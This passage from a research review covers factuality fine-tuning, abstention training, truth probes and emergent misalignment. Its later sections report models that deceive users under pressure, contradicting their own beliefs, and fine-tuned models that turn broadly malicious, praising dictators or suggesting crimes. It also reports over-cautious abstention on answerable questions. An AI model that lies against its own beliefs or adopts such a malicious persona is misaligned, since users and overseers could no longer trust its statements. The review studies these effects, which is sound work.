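Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, found that training on more accurate biographies can make a model less accurate. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 on biographies of 500 people and tested it on 183 others. The model wrote some of the training biographies unaided and others with a search tool that supplied reference texts, which made those much more accurate.

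| What the researchers did | FActScore | False claims per biography |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 39.1 | 22.0 |
| No training, but with search | 55.4 | 15.9 |
| Imitate the model's own biographies | 37.9 | 21.8 |
| Imitate the biographies written with search | 35.7 | 23.7 |
| DPO on pairs of its own biographies, ranked by FActScore | 41.6 | 20.7 |
| DPO preferring those written with search to its own | 23.5 | 34.9 |

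Training the model to prefer the more accurate biographies raised its false claims by more than half. Lin and colleagues think this is because those biographies contained facts the model had never learned. Suppose the search tool finds the year Elling qualified as an engineer, and the model never learned that date. The training example then teaches the model to state a date confidently without knowing it. After many such examples, it may learn to give confident dates for everybody.

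The biographies written with search may also have differed in style, and a model trained with DPO can learn those differences too. But the explanation fits the milder result from imitation, and it matters for honesty because a true text can still train a model to make claims that its own knowledge doesn't support.

*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) reports a similar pattern in biographies, plot summaries and definitions of medical terms. The researchers had three models of about 7 billion parameters write training texts, then removed the claims that a probe of each model's activations classified as false. Training Mistral-7B on the remaining text raised the share of correct claims in its biographies from 29.6% to 76.6%. Training it on Wikipedia text of similar length raised the share to only 54.9%.

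Much of that gain came from the model writing less. The average biography shrank from 63 claims to about 10, and the model declined to write one 29.3% of the time, up from 1.2%. By a rough calculation, the average number of correct claims in the biographies it did write fell from about 19 to 8. When the researchers kept a random selection of claims instead of those selected using the probe, the share of correct claims still rose to 53.4%. So about half of the improvement required no information about which claims were true, and the probe accounted for the rest.

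Training in one of the three domains also improved accuracy in the others, though training in the same domain worked better. This is more encouraging than the results from Yuan and colleagues, possibly because the probe marked individual claims by whether the model seemed to treat them as true, while Yuan and colleagues originally built their pairs by comparing whole biographies with Wikipedia. But if the model learned to be brief, that habit would also carry over to medical definitions, and might raise its score there even if it had learned nothing about its own knowledge.

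### Learning when not to answer

Yang and colleagues report the most striking transfer between question sets. In their method, CASAL, the model first answers each training question ten times. They label a question known if at least seven answers are right and unknown if at least seven are wrong.

They then record the activations in one layer at the last token of each question. Let *u* be the average for unknown questions and *k* the average for known ones. The training gives each question a target activation:

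- For an unknown question, the current activation + α(*u* − *k*).
- For a known question, the current activation + α(*k* − *u*).

The constant α sets the size of the push. Yang and colleagues train that one layer to produce the targets, which moves the activations for the two groups of questions further apart. The training set contains no example answers to copy. The model becomes more likely to abstain on unknown questions because their activations now lie further towards the "unknown" side.

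Researchers trained a model on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and tested it on another set, EntityQA. Among questions the model did not know, the share it tried to answer fell from 50.7% to 11.7%. Its accuracy on questions it did know stayed at about 96%, and it wrongly declined 13.8% of those, up from 12.9%.

The starting figure of 50.7% may be a copying error, because Yang and colleagues give exactly the same baseline for a different set of questions and report other baselines for EntityQA elsewhere. The comparison between training methods does not depend on it. More conventional abstention training also carried over to EntityQA, so transfer doesn't require special access to activations. Models that imitated examples answered 23.1% of the unknown questions, models trained with DPO answered 18.3%, and models trained with reinforcement learning answered 12.8%.

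There are good reasons to expect that learning to abstain will carry over to other subjects better than learning to write accurately. Training on biographies cannot teach a model a drug dose it never learned, so it can improve medical answers only if the model makes better use of what it has stored or leaves out what it is uncertain about. Learning to decline when uncertain requires no medical knowledge if the internal signs of uncertainty are similar on every subject. Declining is also much the same on every subject, whereas writing accurately about a person's career has little in common with writing accurately about side effects.

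This kind of abstention is closer to honesty than a high FActScore is, because the training labels depend on which questions the model itself answered correctly. If the training works, the model says "I don't know" mostly when it lacks the information.

But these results are hard to compare directly with the biography results. Yang and colleagues changed the questions but kept the task, since TriviaQA and EntityQA both consist of short questions with definite answers, and they did not test longer answers. Yuan and colleagues found that accuracy fell when the task changed from writing biographies to answering short questions. Training can also make a model too cautious on new questions. The model that learned to abstain by imitation declined 29.8% of the EntityQA questions that it could have answered.

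### Reinforcement learning with a reward for abstaining

Since 2025, several groups have used reinforcement learning to reduce false statements. The model writes its own answers, software scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives a correct answer 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1, and compares this with a reward that gives 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else.

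Their training method samples a group of answers to each question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average:

advantage = (reward − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. If a group contains one abstention and one wrong answer, the two-way reward gives both −1, so both have an advantage of zero and the model doesn't learn to prefer either. The three-way reward gives the abstention 0 and the wrong answer −1, which results in advantages of 1 and −1. If the group also contains correct answers, those score highest, so the model learns to answer.

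The table shows average results on four sets of questions, answered without search. The last column is what remains after subtracting correct and wrong answers from the total.

| Model and training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, no extra training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, two-way reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, three-way reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
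| Qwen2.5-7B, no extra training | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, two-way reward | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, three-way reward | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |

Rewarding only correct answers led both models to get more questions right but also to state more falsehoods, because they stopped declining questions they couldn't answer. The three-way reward cut wrong answers by more than half in Llama and by almost four-fifths in Qwen. It also reduced correct answers, by about one in 30 in Llama and almost one in five in Qwen. A user might not want a model that declines two-thirds of the questions, though these were hard ones for models of this size.

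The four sets already cover a wide range of general knowledge, so these results are better evidence about the choice of reward than about transfer to a new subject. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing transfer, although it uses a variant of DPO rather than reinforcement learning. The variant reverses the preference in any training pair where the preferred answer is the less factual one, and gives extra weight to pairs where only one answer is factual. The hallucination rate of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model fell from 42.4% to 8.4%. On TruthfulQA, a separate test built around common misconceptions, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model picked the right answer 58.5% of the time, up from 50.0%. The gain on this unfamiliar test was much smaller, and the training was not limited to biographies.

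Newer reward schemes may deal with the problem of coarse feedback. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) describes two of them. One splits each answer into single statements and bases the reward on a verdict on each one, and the other rewards factual accuracy at each step of the model's reasoning. If Yuan and colleagues are right, these methods should transfer better, but no one seems to have trained a model this way on biographies alone and then tested it on medicine or law.

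Some recent work still tests only biographies. In *Factuality on Demand*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Mistral-7B to meet the level of accuracy a user requests. When they asked for complete accuracy, the share of biographies with no false claims rose from zero to 23.6%. They trained on 450 people and tested on 183 others, using the same request for a biography each time.

### How far the results apply to current models

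Nearly all of these experiments used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, many released in 2023 or 2024. Today's leading models store far more facts, often reason at length before answering, and can search the web. Companies have also made accuracy training a standard part of model development, according to *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning*. Extra training on biographies would probably add less to these models, just as it added less to Llama-2-Chat than to the simpler version of Llama-2.

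Lin and colleagues trained the largest model in this group of studies, the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2, on many kinds of factual question. Its FActScore on those kinds of question rose from 38.6 to 48.2, but on biographies it rose only from 44.7 to 47.1. Transfer in the opposite direction, from general questions to biographies, was again positive but small. Ordinary training for helpfulness raised the number of false claims per biography from 26.8 to 35.0, mostly because the model wrote longer answers. A developer who improves accuracy could therefore lose the benefit in a later round of training for something else.

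By 2025, making models larger had not been enough to stop them from making false claims. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) notes that the leading models of the time got only about 40% of their claims right on one set of deliberately difficult prompts. Models have improved a great deal since then, so that figure is now a poor guide to how often they make things up.

Some of the findings depend less on model size than others. A reward that treats abstentions and wrong answers alike will discourage any model from saying it doesn't know, however much it knows. Training a model to state facts it never learned should also remain risky, although fewer facts will be new to a larger model. The results on false premises are much harder to extend to other models. Llama-2 and Llama-3 are similar in size, come from the same company and had the same kind of training on biographies, yet their scores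 moved in opposite directions. On that evidence, no one can predict even whether a current model's scores would rise or fall without testing it.

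## Whether models represent truth in one general way

People who expect training away false claims in biographies to reduce false claims on other subjects assume that a model uses one internal signal of truth for every subject. Researchers test this by training a probe on a model's activations for one subject and trying it on another. Their results differ a lot, partly because they don't all measure the same thing. Models seem to have a fairly general signal of whether a simple statement they read is true, but signals of error in the answers they write carry over less well between subjects. Even if the signal is general, training on biographies might not use it.

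### How a truth probe works

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, trained some of their probes on statements about cities, such as:

- The city of Lyon is in France. (true)
- The city of Lyon is in Peru. (false)

They fed each statement to a model and recorded the activations in one layer at the end of the sentence. They then averaged the activations for the true statements (μ⁺) and for the false ones (μ⁻) and took the difference:

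θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻.

This "truth direction" points from the average false statement to the average true one. For a new statement with activations *x*, measured from the overall average, the probe's estimate of the probability that it is true is

p = σ(θ · *x*).

Here θ · *x* means multiplying each number in θ by the matching number in *x* and adding the results, and σ again converts the total to a value between 0 and 1.

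Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If the true statements average (3, 1) and the false ones (1, 1), then θ is (2, 0) and the overall average is (2, 1). A new statement at (2.5, 4) differs from that average by (0.5, 3). Multiplying each difference by the matching number in θ and adding the results gives 2 × 0.5 + 0 × 3 = 1. Since σ(1) is about 0.73, the probe classifies the statement as probably true.

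High accuracy on more cities would be weak evidence that the probe detects truth. "Lyon" and "France" often appear together in ordinary text, so the probe might be measuring how closely the two words are associated. Testing it on other kinds of statement, where a close association between words doesn't reliably indicate truth, can reveal this.

Transfer also matters for fixes, because training that relied on a signal specific to claims about people would not help with drug doses.

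### Evidence for a shared signal

Marks and Tegmark studied three sizes of Llama-2. In the two larger ones, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers ("Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four") classified statements about the meanings of Spanish words with more than 95% accuracy. The two subjects have almost nothing in common, so the probes are unlikely to have relied on a cue specific to one topic. Probes also transferred better in larger models, which gives some reason to expect a more general signal in today's systems.

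They also checked whether their probes were only detecting plausible text. After the words "The city of Paris is not in", a model gives "France" a high probability, though it would make the statement false. Probes trained to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on some sets of statements like this, where the true ending is usually the less likely one. The truth probes must therefore have detected something beyond plausibility.

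According to *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024), Levinstein and Herrmann had tested a probe that other researchers trained only on affirmative statements, and found that it failed when they inserted the word "not". They concluded that the probe had learned a feature that correlated with truth in its training statements but not elsewhere.

Bürger and colleagues offer a more optimistic explanation, that the old probe had mixed up two directions. They approximate the activations for a statement as

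activations ≈ topic average + τ*g* + τ*sq*.

Here τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and *s* is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The direction *g* points from false to true for both affirmative and negated statements, while *q* reverses for negated ones.

Suppose *g* is (1, 0) and *q* is (0, 1). Relative to the topic average, true affirmative statements lie at (1, 1) and false ones at (−1, −1), so a probe trained on them learns the direction (1, 1). A true negated statement lies at (1, −1) and scores 1 − 1 = 0, so the probe can't classify it. If *q* were stronger than *g*, the probe would label true negated statements false and false ones true. Training on both affirmative and negated statements makes it possible to isolate *g*.

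Their main experiments used Llama-3-8B and six topics, such as where various inventors lived. They trained probes on five topics at a time and tested them on the sixth, where accuracy averaged about 94%. The probes were only slightly less accurate on German translations. Models from Google and Mistral had similar pairs of directions.

The probes also detected lies in role play. In one scenario the model played an estate agent who needed to sell a house with a hidden termite problem, and it told the buyer that it knew of no bugs. Bürger and colleagues' probe, trained only on simple factual statements, correctly classified 94% of 104 unambiguous lies and truthful replies, compared with 79% for an ordinary linear probe. The prompts in these scenarios included the truth, so the model did not have to recall a fact about a real person.

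*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) suggests why a model would learn such a signal without being trained to be truthful. True statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones, so a model that can distinguish the two kinds of text can better predict the next words. In the paper's experiments, a one-layer toy model first memorized individual facts and only much later separated true from false.

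On this account, a model's truth signal is as useful for continuing a false text as a true one, so the model could represent truth very well and still produce falsehoods whenever the context makes them likely.

### Changing the signal to change the answer

A probe can read information that the model never uses. To check for this, Marks and Tegmark altered the activations directly. They showed a model two statements about Spanish words, each labelled TRUE or FALSE, followed by a third for it to label. They added θ to the model's activations while it processed a false statement and subtracted θ while it processed a true one.

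They scored the change on a scale from 0 to 1. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means the model labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it does true ones, or the reverse. For example, if the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE averages 0.6 for true statements and −0.6 for false ones, a score of 0.85 would move the average for false statements to about 0.42.

A direction learned from statements about cities and their negations scored 0.85 for making false statements seem true to the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.97 for the reverse. The direction came from one subject but changed the model's answers about another, which is stronger evidence of a shared signal than accurate classification alone.

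Two other results make this harder to interpret. Directions found by logistic regression, a more common way of training probes, classified the Spanish statements about as well but scored only 0.33 and 0.52. A probe can evidently be accurate without finding the direction that most affects the model's answers. A direction learned from likely and unlikely text unrelated to facts scored 0.70 and 0.54, which Marks and Tegmark could not explain.

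The model was also labeling statements, which is very different from writing a biography. Changing how it labels a finished sentence does not show that the same signal affects which sentences it writes.

Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they used only simple, uncontroversial statements, so they can't distinguish "true" from "commonly believed" or "verifiable", an objection they credit to Levinstein and Herrmann. The difference hardly matters for Spanish vocabulary, but it could matter a great deal for Marta Elling, the invented engineer. If hundreds of web pages repeated the false claim that she lost her licence, a signal of common belief would mark the claim as true.

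### Errors in the model's own answers

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) probed answers that models had written themselves. They tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on ten sets of questions, including trivia, mathematics and the sentiment of film reviews. They found that the signal of whether an answer was correct was strongest at the tokens containing the answer, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city".

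The measure, AUROC, is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen right one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. For a chat-tuned Mistral model answering trivia questions, moving the probe from the end of the reply to the answer token raised the score from 0.71 to 0.85.

But the probes transferred only between tasks that needed similar skills, such as recalling facts. On other tasks they did no better than simple measures based on the model's output probabilities. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models encode several separate notions of truth.

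This conflicts less with the evidence for a shared signal than it seems to, because Marks and Tegmark explicitly exclude question answering from what they mean by truth, and misjudging the tone of a film review is a very different failure from inventing a birth date. For training that corrects false claims about people, the transfer that matters most is from facts about people to facts about other things, and Orgad and colleagues found transfer between tasks that depend on recall.

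In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) report a more discouraging result. Earlier researchers had identified "hallucination neurons", fewer than 0.1% of the neurons in a model's feed-forward layers, whose activity predicted wrong answers to trivia questions. Vaddi and Vaddi looked for such neurons in six domains and five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. They scored each neuron by its activity multiplied by the strength of its outgoing connections. They then trained a detector for each domain, using a method that keeps only the most useful neurons, and tested each detector on all six domains.

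The detectors had an average AUROC of 0.783 in their own domains and 0.563 in the other five. The last column of the table shows the averages for those five domains.

| Domain | Task | Same domain | Other five domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Answering trivia questions | 0.861 | 0.589 |
| Legal | Identifying what a court held | 0.796 | 0.570 |
| Financial | Judging the tone of financial text | 0.811 | 0.555 |
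| Science | Answering school science questions | 0.802 | 0.584 |
| Moral | Judging everyday conduct | 0.846 | 0.575 |
| Code | Finding security flaws | 0.585 | 0.507 |

Some pairs did better. A detector trained on science scored 0.722 on law, and one trained on law scored 0.698 on science. Others did worse than chance. In one model, a detector trained on code scored 0.210 on moral questions, so it usually rated right answers as more suspect than wrong ones.

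Vaddi and Vaddi's evidence is too weak to support their inference that hallucination has no single neural signature. They count every wrong answer as a hallucination, including a wrong judgement about tone or morals, so several of the domains have little to do with stating false facts. Some of the tests used as few as 26 questions. Even within one domain, a detector retrained from a different random start selected many different neurons. On average, two versions shared only 47% of all the neurons that either had selected. If many neurons carry similar information, two detectors could select different ones without the model having two separate mechanisms.

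The most relevant result is probably that detectors trained on trivia scored only 0.604 on science questions. Both tasks involve factual knowledge, though the science questions also need reasoning. The low score suggests that a signal learned from biographies may not work for medicine.

Switching the neurons off also did little to fix the errors. When Vaddi and Vaddi tried it, the rate of wrong answers changed by less than a fifth of a percentage point. The neurons may indicate an error without doing much to cause it.

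Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond In-Domain Detection*, found similarly weak transfer with probes that read a whole layer. They trained on one of six sets of questions and tested on the other five, using four models of up to 14 billion parameters. The probe based on Marks and Tegmark's method had an average AUROC of about 0.56, and two other standard probes scored only slightly better or worse. The same kind of probe can evidently transfer well on short statements given to the model but badly on longer answers it generates.

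Deng and colleagues had more success with a measure of how stable the model's later answers were. After the first answer they continued the conversation until the model had replied 20 times, and used a probe to score each reply for signs of error. They then looked for the sharpest spike:

spike = largest value of |S(*k* + 1) − 2S(*k*) + S(*k* − 1)|,

where S(*k*) is the score of reply *k*. Scores of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.2 in a row give a spike of 1.4, while 0.4, 0.5 and 0.4 give only 0.2. Conversations that began with a false answer tended to have larger spikes, because the model kept reversing itself. The average AUROC was between 0.75 and 0.79 across the four models, on sets of questions that the probe had not trained on. There may be a general sign of hallucination, then, even if it is not a single direction that a probe can read from one answer. But a sign that emerges over 20 replies comes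 too late to stop the first false claim.

Overall, the evidence fits Ying and colleagues' conclusion that some representations of truth are general and others are specific to a domain. For example, when Bürger and colleagues removed both of their general directions from the training activations, a probe could still separate true statements about cities from false ones, but it did not generalize to other topics.

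### Probes on models trained to answer wrongly

*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (Zolfaghari, 2026) appears to show almost perfect transfer. Zolfaghari made two copies of each of five models with 1.4 to 9 billion parameters. She fine-tuned one copy on correct answers from TruthfulQA, the test built around common misconceptions, and the other on plausible wrong answers. She then trained probes to tell the two copies' activations apart.

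On TruthfulQA, the probes reached an AUROC of 1.000 for four of the models and 0.9997 for the smallest. She then tested the same probes on MMLU, a set of exam questions on subjects from biology to philosophy. They scored at least 0.993 for four models and 0.913 for the smallest. If the probes were detecting dishonesty, this would be strong evidence that models represent it the same way on every subject.

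Zolfaghari warns against this interpretation. As a control, she fine-tuned two more copies on random sets of examples unrelated to the difference between right and wrong answers. Probes told these copies apart too, with scores of 0.99 to 1.00. Fine-tuning apparently leaves a detectable change in the activations whatever the training data contain. A probe that detects which copy is running would work on every subject, because the copy doesn't change from one subject to the next.

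The fingerprint may not be the whole explanation, because its direction was almost unrelated to the one that separated the correctly trained copies from the wrongly trained ones. But removing the fingerprint made the probes less certain, by 4% to 23% on one measure, so the two signals may overlap.

The probes also failed when Zolfaghari reworded the TruthfulQA questions, scoring only 0.52 to 0.59. This is strange, because the signal of dishonesty had carried over from popular misconceptions to college physics. She explains the failure by saying that the signal depends on surface wording. She also notes that the copies she used for this test may have had different fine-tuning settings, because she had lost the original computing setup. If so, part of the drop could come from a changed fingerprint.

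Adding the supposed dishonesty direction to a model's activations was also inconclusive. Changes large enough to affect the error rate often turned the replies into strings of repeated words.

Zolfaghari does not claim that the wrongly trained models still represented the right answers. They could have come to treat the wrong answers as true. They would then be inaccurate but honest, and even a perfect probe would not have found lying.

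### Whether the name is familiar

A model may also have a signal that it recognises a name, which is different from a signal that a statement is true. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for this recognition signal in two Gemma 2 models and one Llama model by asking them about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and they left out the rest.

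The researchers found the signal using a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into many components, only a few of which are active at once. Some components were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones, and the same components did this for all four kinds of name. The misspelling "Michael Joordan" and the made-up film title "20 Angry Men" activated the component for unknown names, while the corresponding real names activated the component for known names.

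Ferrando and colleagues then strengthened these components while a chat model answered questions. Strengthening the "unknown" component in the smaller Gemma model made it decline nearly all of 100 questions about unfamiliar names, and could also make it decline a question about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the "known" component had a smaller effect overall, but it led the model to invent details about Wilson Brown, a made-up player it otherwise declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in the two larger models.

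They also found part of the mechanism. As a model answers, some of its attention heads copy facts from the position of the name to where the answer will appear. The "unknown" component makes these heads attend less to the name, so it interferes with recall as well as encouraging refusal.

This suggests how a model could invent facts about a person it knows only slightly. Suppose Elling's name appears in a few articles about bridges. The model recognises the name, the "known" component becomes active, and the model becomes less likely to say "I don't know". If a user asks for her date of birth, the model may make one up. Recognising a name shows only that the model has stored something about the person, which may not include the fact the user wants.

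Someone who shares a name with a celebrity could have the same problem, because the name would be familiar even if the model had no information about that person. This is an inference from the Wilson Brown example, where the researchers forced the error. They left out the names in between, including those for which the error seems most likely to occur naturally.

### From a shared signal to shared behaviour

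Even if a model has one general signal of truth, training it to stop making false claims about people won't necessarily stop it from inventing drug doses. That also depends on whether the training reduces errors by making the model rely more on the general signal. The model could instead learn to rely on someone's name, the style of a biography or a signal of truth that works only for people.

A simplified calculation shows why the choice of training examples matters. Suppose a developer trains a model to withhold false claims about Elling, and that its tendency to withhold a claim is

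*a* × (general signal of falsehood) + *b* × (signal of Elling's name).

Both weights start at zero, and each training step increases a weight in proportion to the strength of its signal. If the general signal has strength 1 and the name has strength 3, the name's weight *b* grows three times as fast as the general signal's weight *a*. Each signal's effect is its weight times its strength, so on claims about Elling the name contributes 3 × 3 = 9 parts of the effect and the general signal contributes 1 × 1 = 1 part. A false drug dose does not involve her name, so a tenth of the effect carries over to it.

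Now suppose the developer trains on false claims about 100 people. Every example strengthens the general signal, but each name applies to only one person. If all the steps are the same size, the general signal contributes 100 parts for each person and the name still contributes 9, so about 92% of the effect carries over to the drug dose.

This supports the earlier argument for training on many people, but the advantage disappears if the model also has a signal specific to falsehoods about people, because that signal would also get stronger with every biography. If it also had a strength of 3, the share that carried over would fall back to about a tenth, however many people the developer included. To raise that share, the developer would need examples from other subjects. Real training is far more complicated than this, but the results with topic-specific probes make such a signal quite plausible.

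The best evidence for the premise comes from Ferrando and colleagues. They found the components for known and unknown names using the base version of Gemma, before Google trained it as a chat model, yet the same components affected when the chat version declined to answer. Google's training data included refusals meant to reduce hallucination, and this training seems to have used a signal the model already had. So developers can sometimes connect an existing internal signal to a new behaviour without targeting that signal directly. But this signal was one of familiarity rather than truth, and Google's training was much broader than a fix for a few complaints.

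There are also reasons to doubt the premise. Orgad and colleagues found that models sometimes encode the right answer but consistently give a wrong one. Two of their four models had already been through chat training, so such training evidently does not guarantee that a model's answers follow its own signal of truth. Yuan and colleagues found that Llama-3 became much worse at rejecting false premises after accuracy training on biographies. It should have become better if the training had made it rely more on a general signal of truth.

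Timing may be another obstacle. Marks and Tegmark read their truth signal at the end of a statement, and Orgad and colleagues found the clearest sign of an error at the answer itself. By then the model has already written the false date, so avoiding the error requires an earlier signal. Orgad and colleagues did find a weaker one at the end of the question, with an AUROC of about 0.76 on trivia for both chat models they report. A signal of familiarity is available even earlier, as soon as the model has processed the name.

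Training against invented biographies therefore seems more likely to use signals of familiarity or uncertainty than a general signal of truth. CASAL, Yang and colleagues' abstention method, is designed to use such signals. Because the components Ferrando and colleagues found also responded to films, cities and songs, ordinary training that relied on them could make a model more likely to admit ignorance about those subjects. It would help less with a half-familiar person whose name already seems known to the model, and there is no obvious reason it would stop a model from misstating something it has stored.

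None of these studies trained a model on biographies and then checked whether the improvement depended on the model's general truth direction. The improvement could also spread to other topics without that direction, for example if training changed the model's persona.

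## When narrow training changes honesty broadly

Fine-tuning a model on one subject can change its answers on others. The best-documented case is emergent misalignment, in which some models give malicious answers to unrelated questions after training on a few thousand harmful answers about computer code or medicine. Some of these models also contradict their own beliefs more often. But most fixes for false claims about people use accurate or harmless examples, and there is much less evidence that such examples improve honesty as broadly as harmful ones damage it.

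### Insecure code and malicious answers

Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* recounts that the trained model praised dictators and recommended crimes in answers unrelated to code. The same code mostly didn't have this effect when the researchers presented it as material for a security course, so the flaws alone can't explain it.

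Another model rated each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment (roughly, how well it fits human values) and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, a threshold meant to exclude gibberish. By this standard, 20% of the answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, but only 6% of the answers to 48 questions that Betley and colleagues had registered in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the original researchers picked the eight afterwards because those questions produced interesting behaviour, so the lower figure is probably the better estimate.

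Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with GPT-4o. The largest change was on a test of deception, where the model did worse by 23.1 percentage points. It also did worse by 19.5 points on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, and by 13.4 points on a new set of 240 sentences to complete.

The effect was much less reliable in 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters. The researchers trained each model twice on insecure code and compared it with a copy trained on secure code, because any fine-tuning can erode a model's alignment. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, two of the largest, became significantly more misaligned both times. Three others did once, and seven never did. Even in DeepSeek-V3.1, the worst affected, the damage was 3.1 points on a ten-point scale in one run and 4.4 in the other.

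The harmful effect tended to be stronger in larger models, which is a reason to take it seriously in today's leading systems. The subject of the training data also matters. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, all of them became more misaligned. However, some of the sentences they used are about human safety, which is close in meaning to bad medical advice.

The security-course control has not always worked either. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports an attempt to reproduce it in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Between 1.8% and 5.2% of answers were misaligned after training on insecure code, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the same code with an educational purpose. The educational purpose did not visibly reduce misalignment in this model, so what the examples imply about the assistant's intentions may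 matter less in some models than in GPT-4o.

A model's overall rate of misalignment is also a poor measure of its honesty. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) used 3,202 test items to measure eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, and found that models with nearly the same overall rate could differ substantially in which kinds they showed.

### Lying under pressure

A model that praises a dictator may be stating what it treats as true, and so be misaligned but not dishonest. To test honesty directly, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, used the MASK benchmark, which compares a model's answers with its own beliefs. They first asked about a fact neutrally, to establish what the model treated as true, then raised the same fact in a situation that gave the model a reason to say something else. In one example, a model that believed a product contained harmful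 substances told a customer that the product was healthy. A model that had only learned false facts would give the same false answer both times, and MASK would not count that as a lie.

Hu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on either correct or wrong answers about code, mathematics or medicine. On the part of MASK that asks a model to provide facts, the honesty score was 56.9 after training on correct mathematics and 34.3 after training on wrong mathematics. For medicine, the scores were 55.1 and 38.0. On the part about disinformation, training on bad code lowered the score from 71.2 to 36.8, but training on wrong mathematics raised it.

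They also used DeceptionBench, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. They counted an answer as deceptive if the reasoning agreed with the model's belief but the final answer contradicted it. Before fine-tuning, 26.94% of the answers were deceptive. The table gives the percentages after fine-tuning.

| Subject of the training data | Correct | Subtly wrong | Severely wrong |
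|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 24.67 | 31.61 | 26.79 |
| Mathematics | 24.00 | 24.29 | 31.07 |
| Medicine | 22.16 | 29.38 | 34.46 |

The rate of deceptive answers rose steadily with the severity of the errors only in medicine. Fine-tuning on severely flawed code barely changed the rate, and subtly wrong mathematics had nearly the same effect as correct mathematics. The percentages imply a test of about 180 questions, so the full rise for medicine is about 22 more deceptive answers, and a difference of two or three percentage points is only four or five answers.

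A developer is more likely to include a few bad examples by accident than to train only on bad ones. Hu and colleagues therefore mixed wrong medical answers into a general training set of about 10,000 examples. When wrong answers made up 1% of the data, or roughly 100 examples, Qwen2.5-7B's honesty in providing facts fell by 25% relative to the original model, and Llama's fell by 8%. The models' scores on tests of general ability stayed about the same, so a developer who checked only those would miss the change.

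The mixtures' results on DeceptionBench were less consistent. In Qwen, 2% bad data raised the deception rate from 18.89% to 22.78%, or about seven more deceptive answers. In Llama, the mixture with 5% bad data had the lowest rate, 21.11%, compared with 25.70% for the general training set alone. The claim that 1% bad data can seriously damage honesty therefore rests mainly on one small model and one part of MASK.

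A model may become less honest even without training on wrong answers. In another experiment, Hu and colleagues simulated people talking to an AI therapist and trained the model on the conversations that those people rated highest. The rate of deception was 27.93% when none of the simulated users had biased views, 30.51% when a tenth did, and 36.52% when all did. A developer who had corrected a model's false claim about someone could in principle make the model less honest later by training it on user ratings.

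Some evidence comes from a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training it on risky financial advice lowered its honesty on MASK from 56.3% to 46.2%. Its rate of misaligned answers changed much more, rising from zero to 40.7%.

The two kinds of damage can also occur separately. In their experiments with code, Schreiber and Goldstein found a significant decline on TruthfulQA in 13 training runs and on their alignment test in seven, but only five runs declined on both. This suggests that a developer can't assume a model is still truthful because it doesn't give malicious answers. TruthfulQA measures accuracy more directly than honesty, however, so the results don't show that the 13 models were lying.

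### Why a narrow lesson spreads

OpenAI's researchers attribute the effect to characters that a model learned in pretraining. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, they fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight fields, including law, health and car maintenance. Every set of wrong answers caused broad misalignment, and none of the matching sets of correct answers did. After training on bad car advice, for example, the model suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly.

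The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to split the model's activations into about 2.1 million components and looked for those that became more active after training. They selected 1,000 candidates and added each one to the original model's activations to see whether it produced misaligned answers. The component with the strongest effect, which they named the "toxic persona", responded in ordinary text to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned copies.

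On this account, training on the bad answers strengthens the toxic character, which then affects the model's other answers. Results from reinforcement learning give this some support. When the researchers rewarded a reasoning model for wrong answers, its written reasoning sometimes referred to a different character, such as a "bad boy persona".

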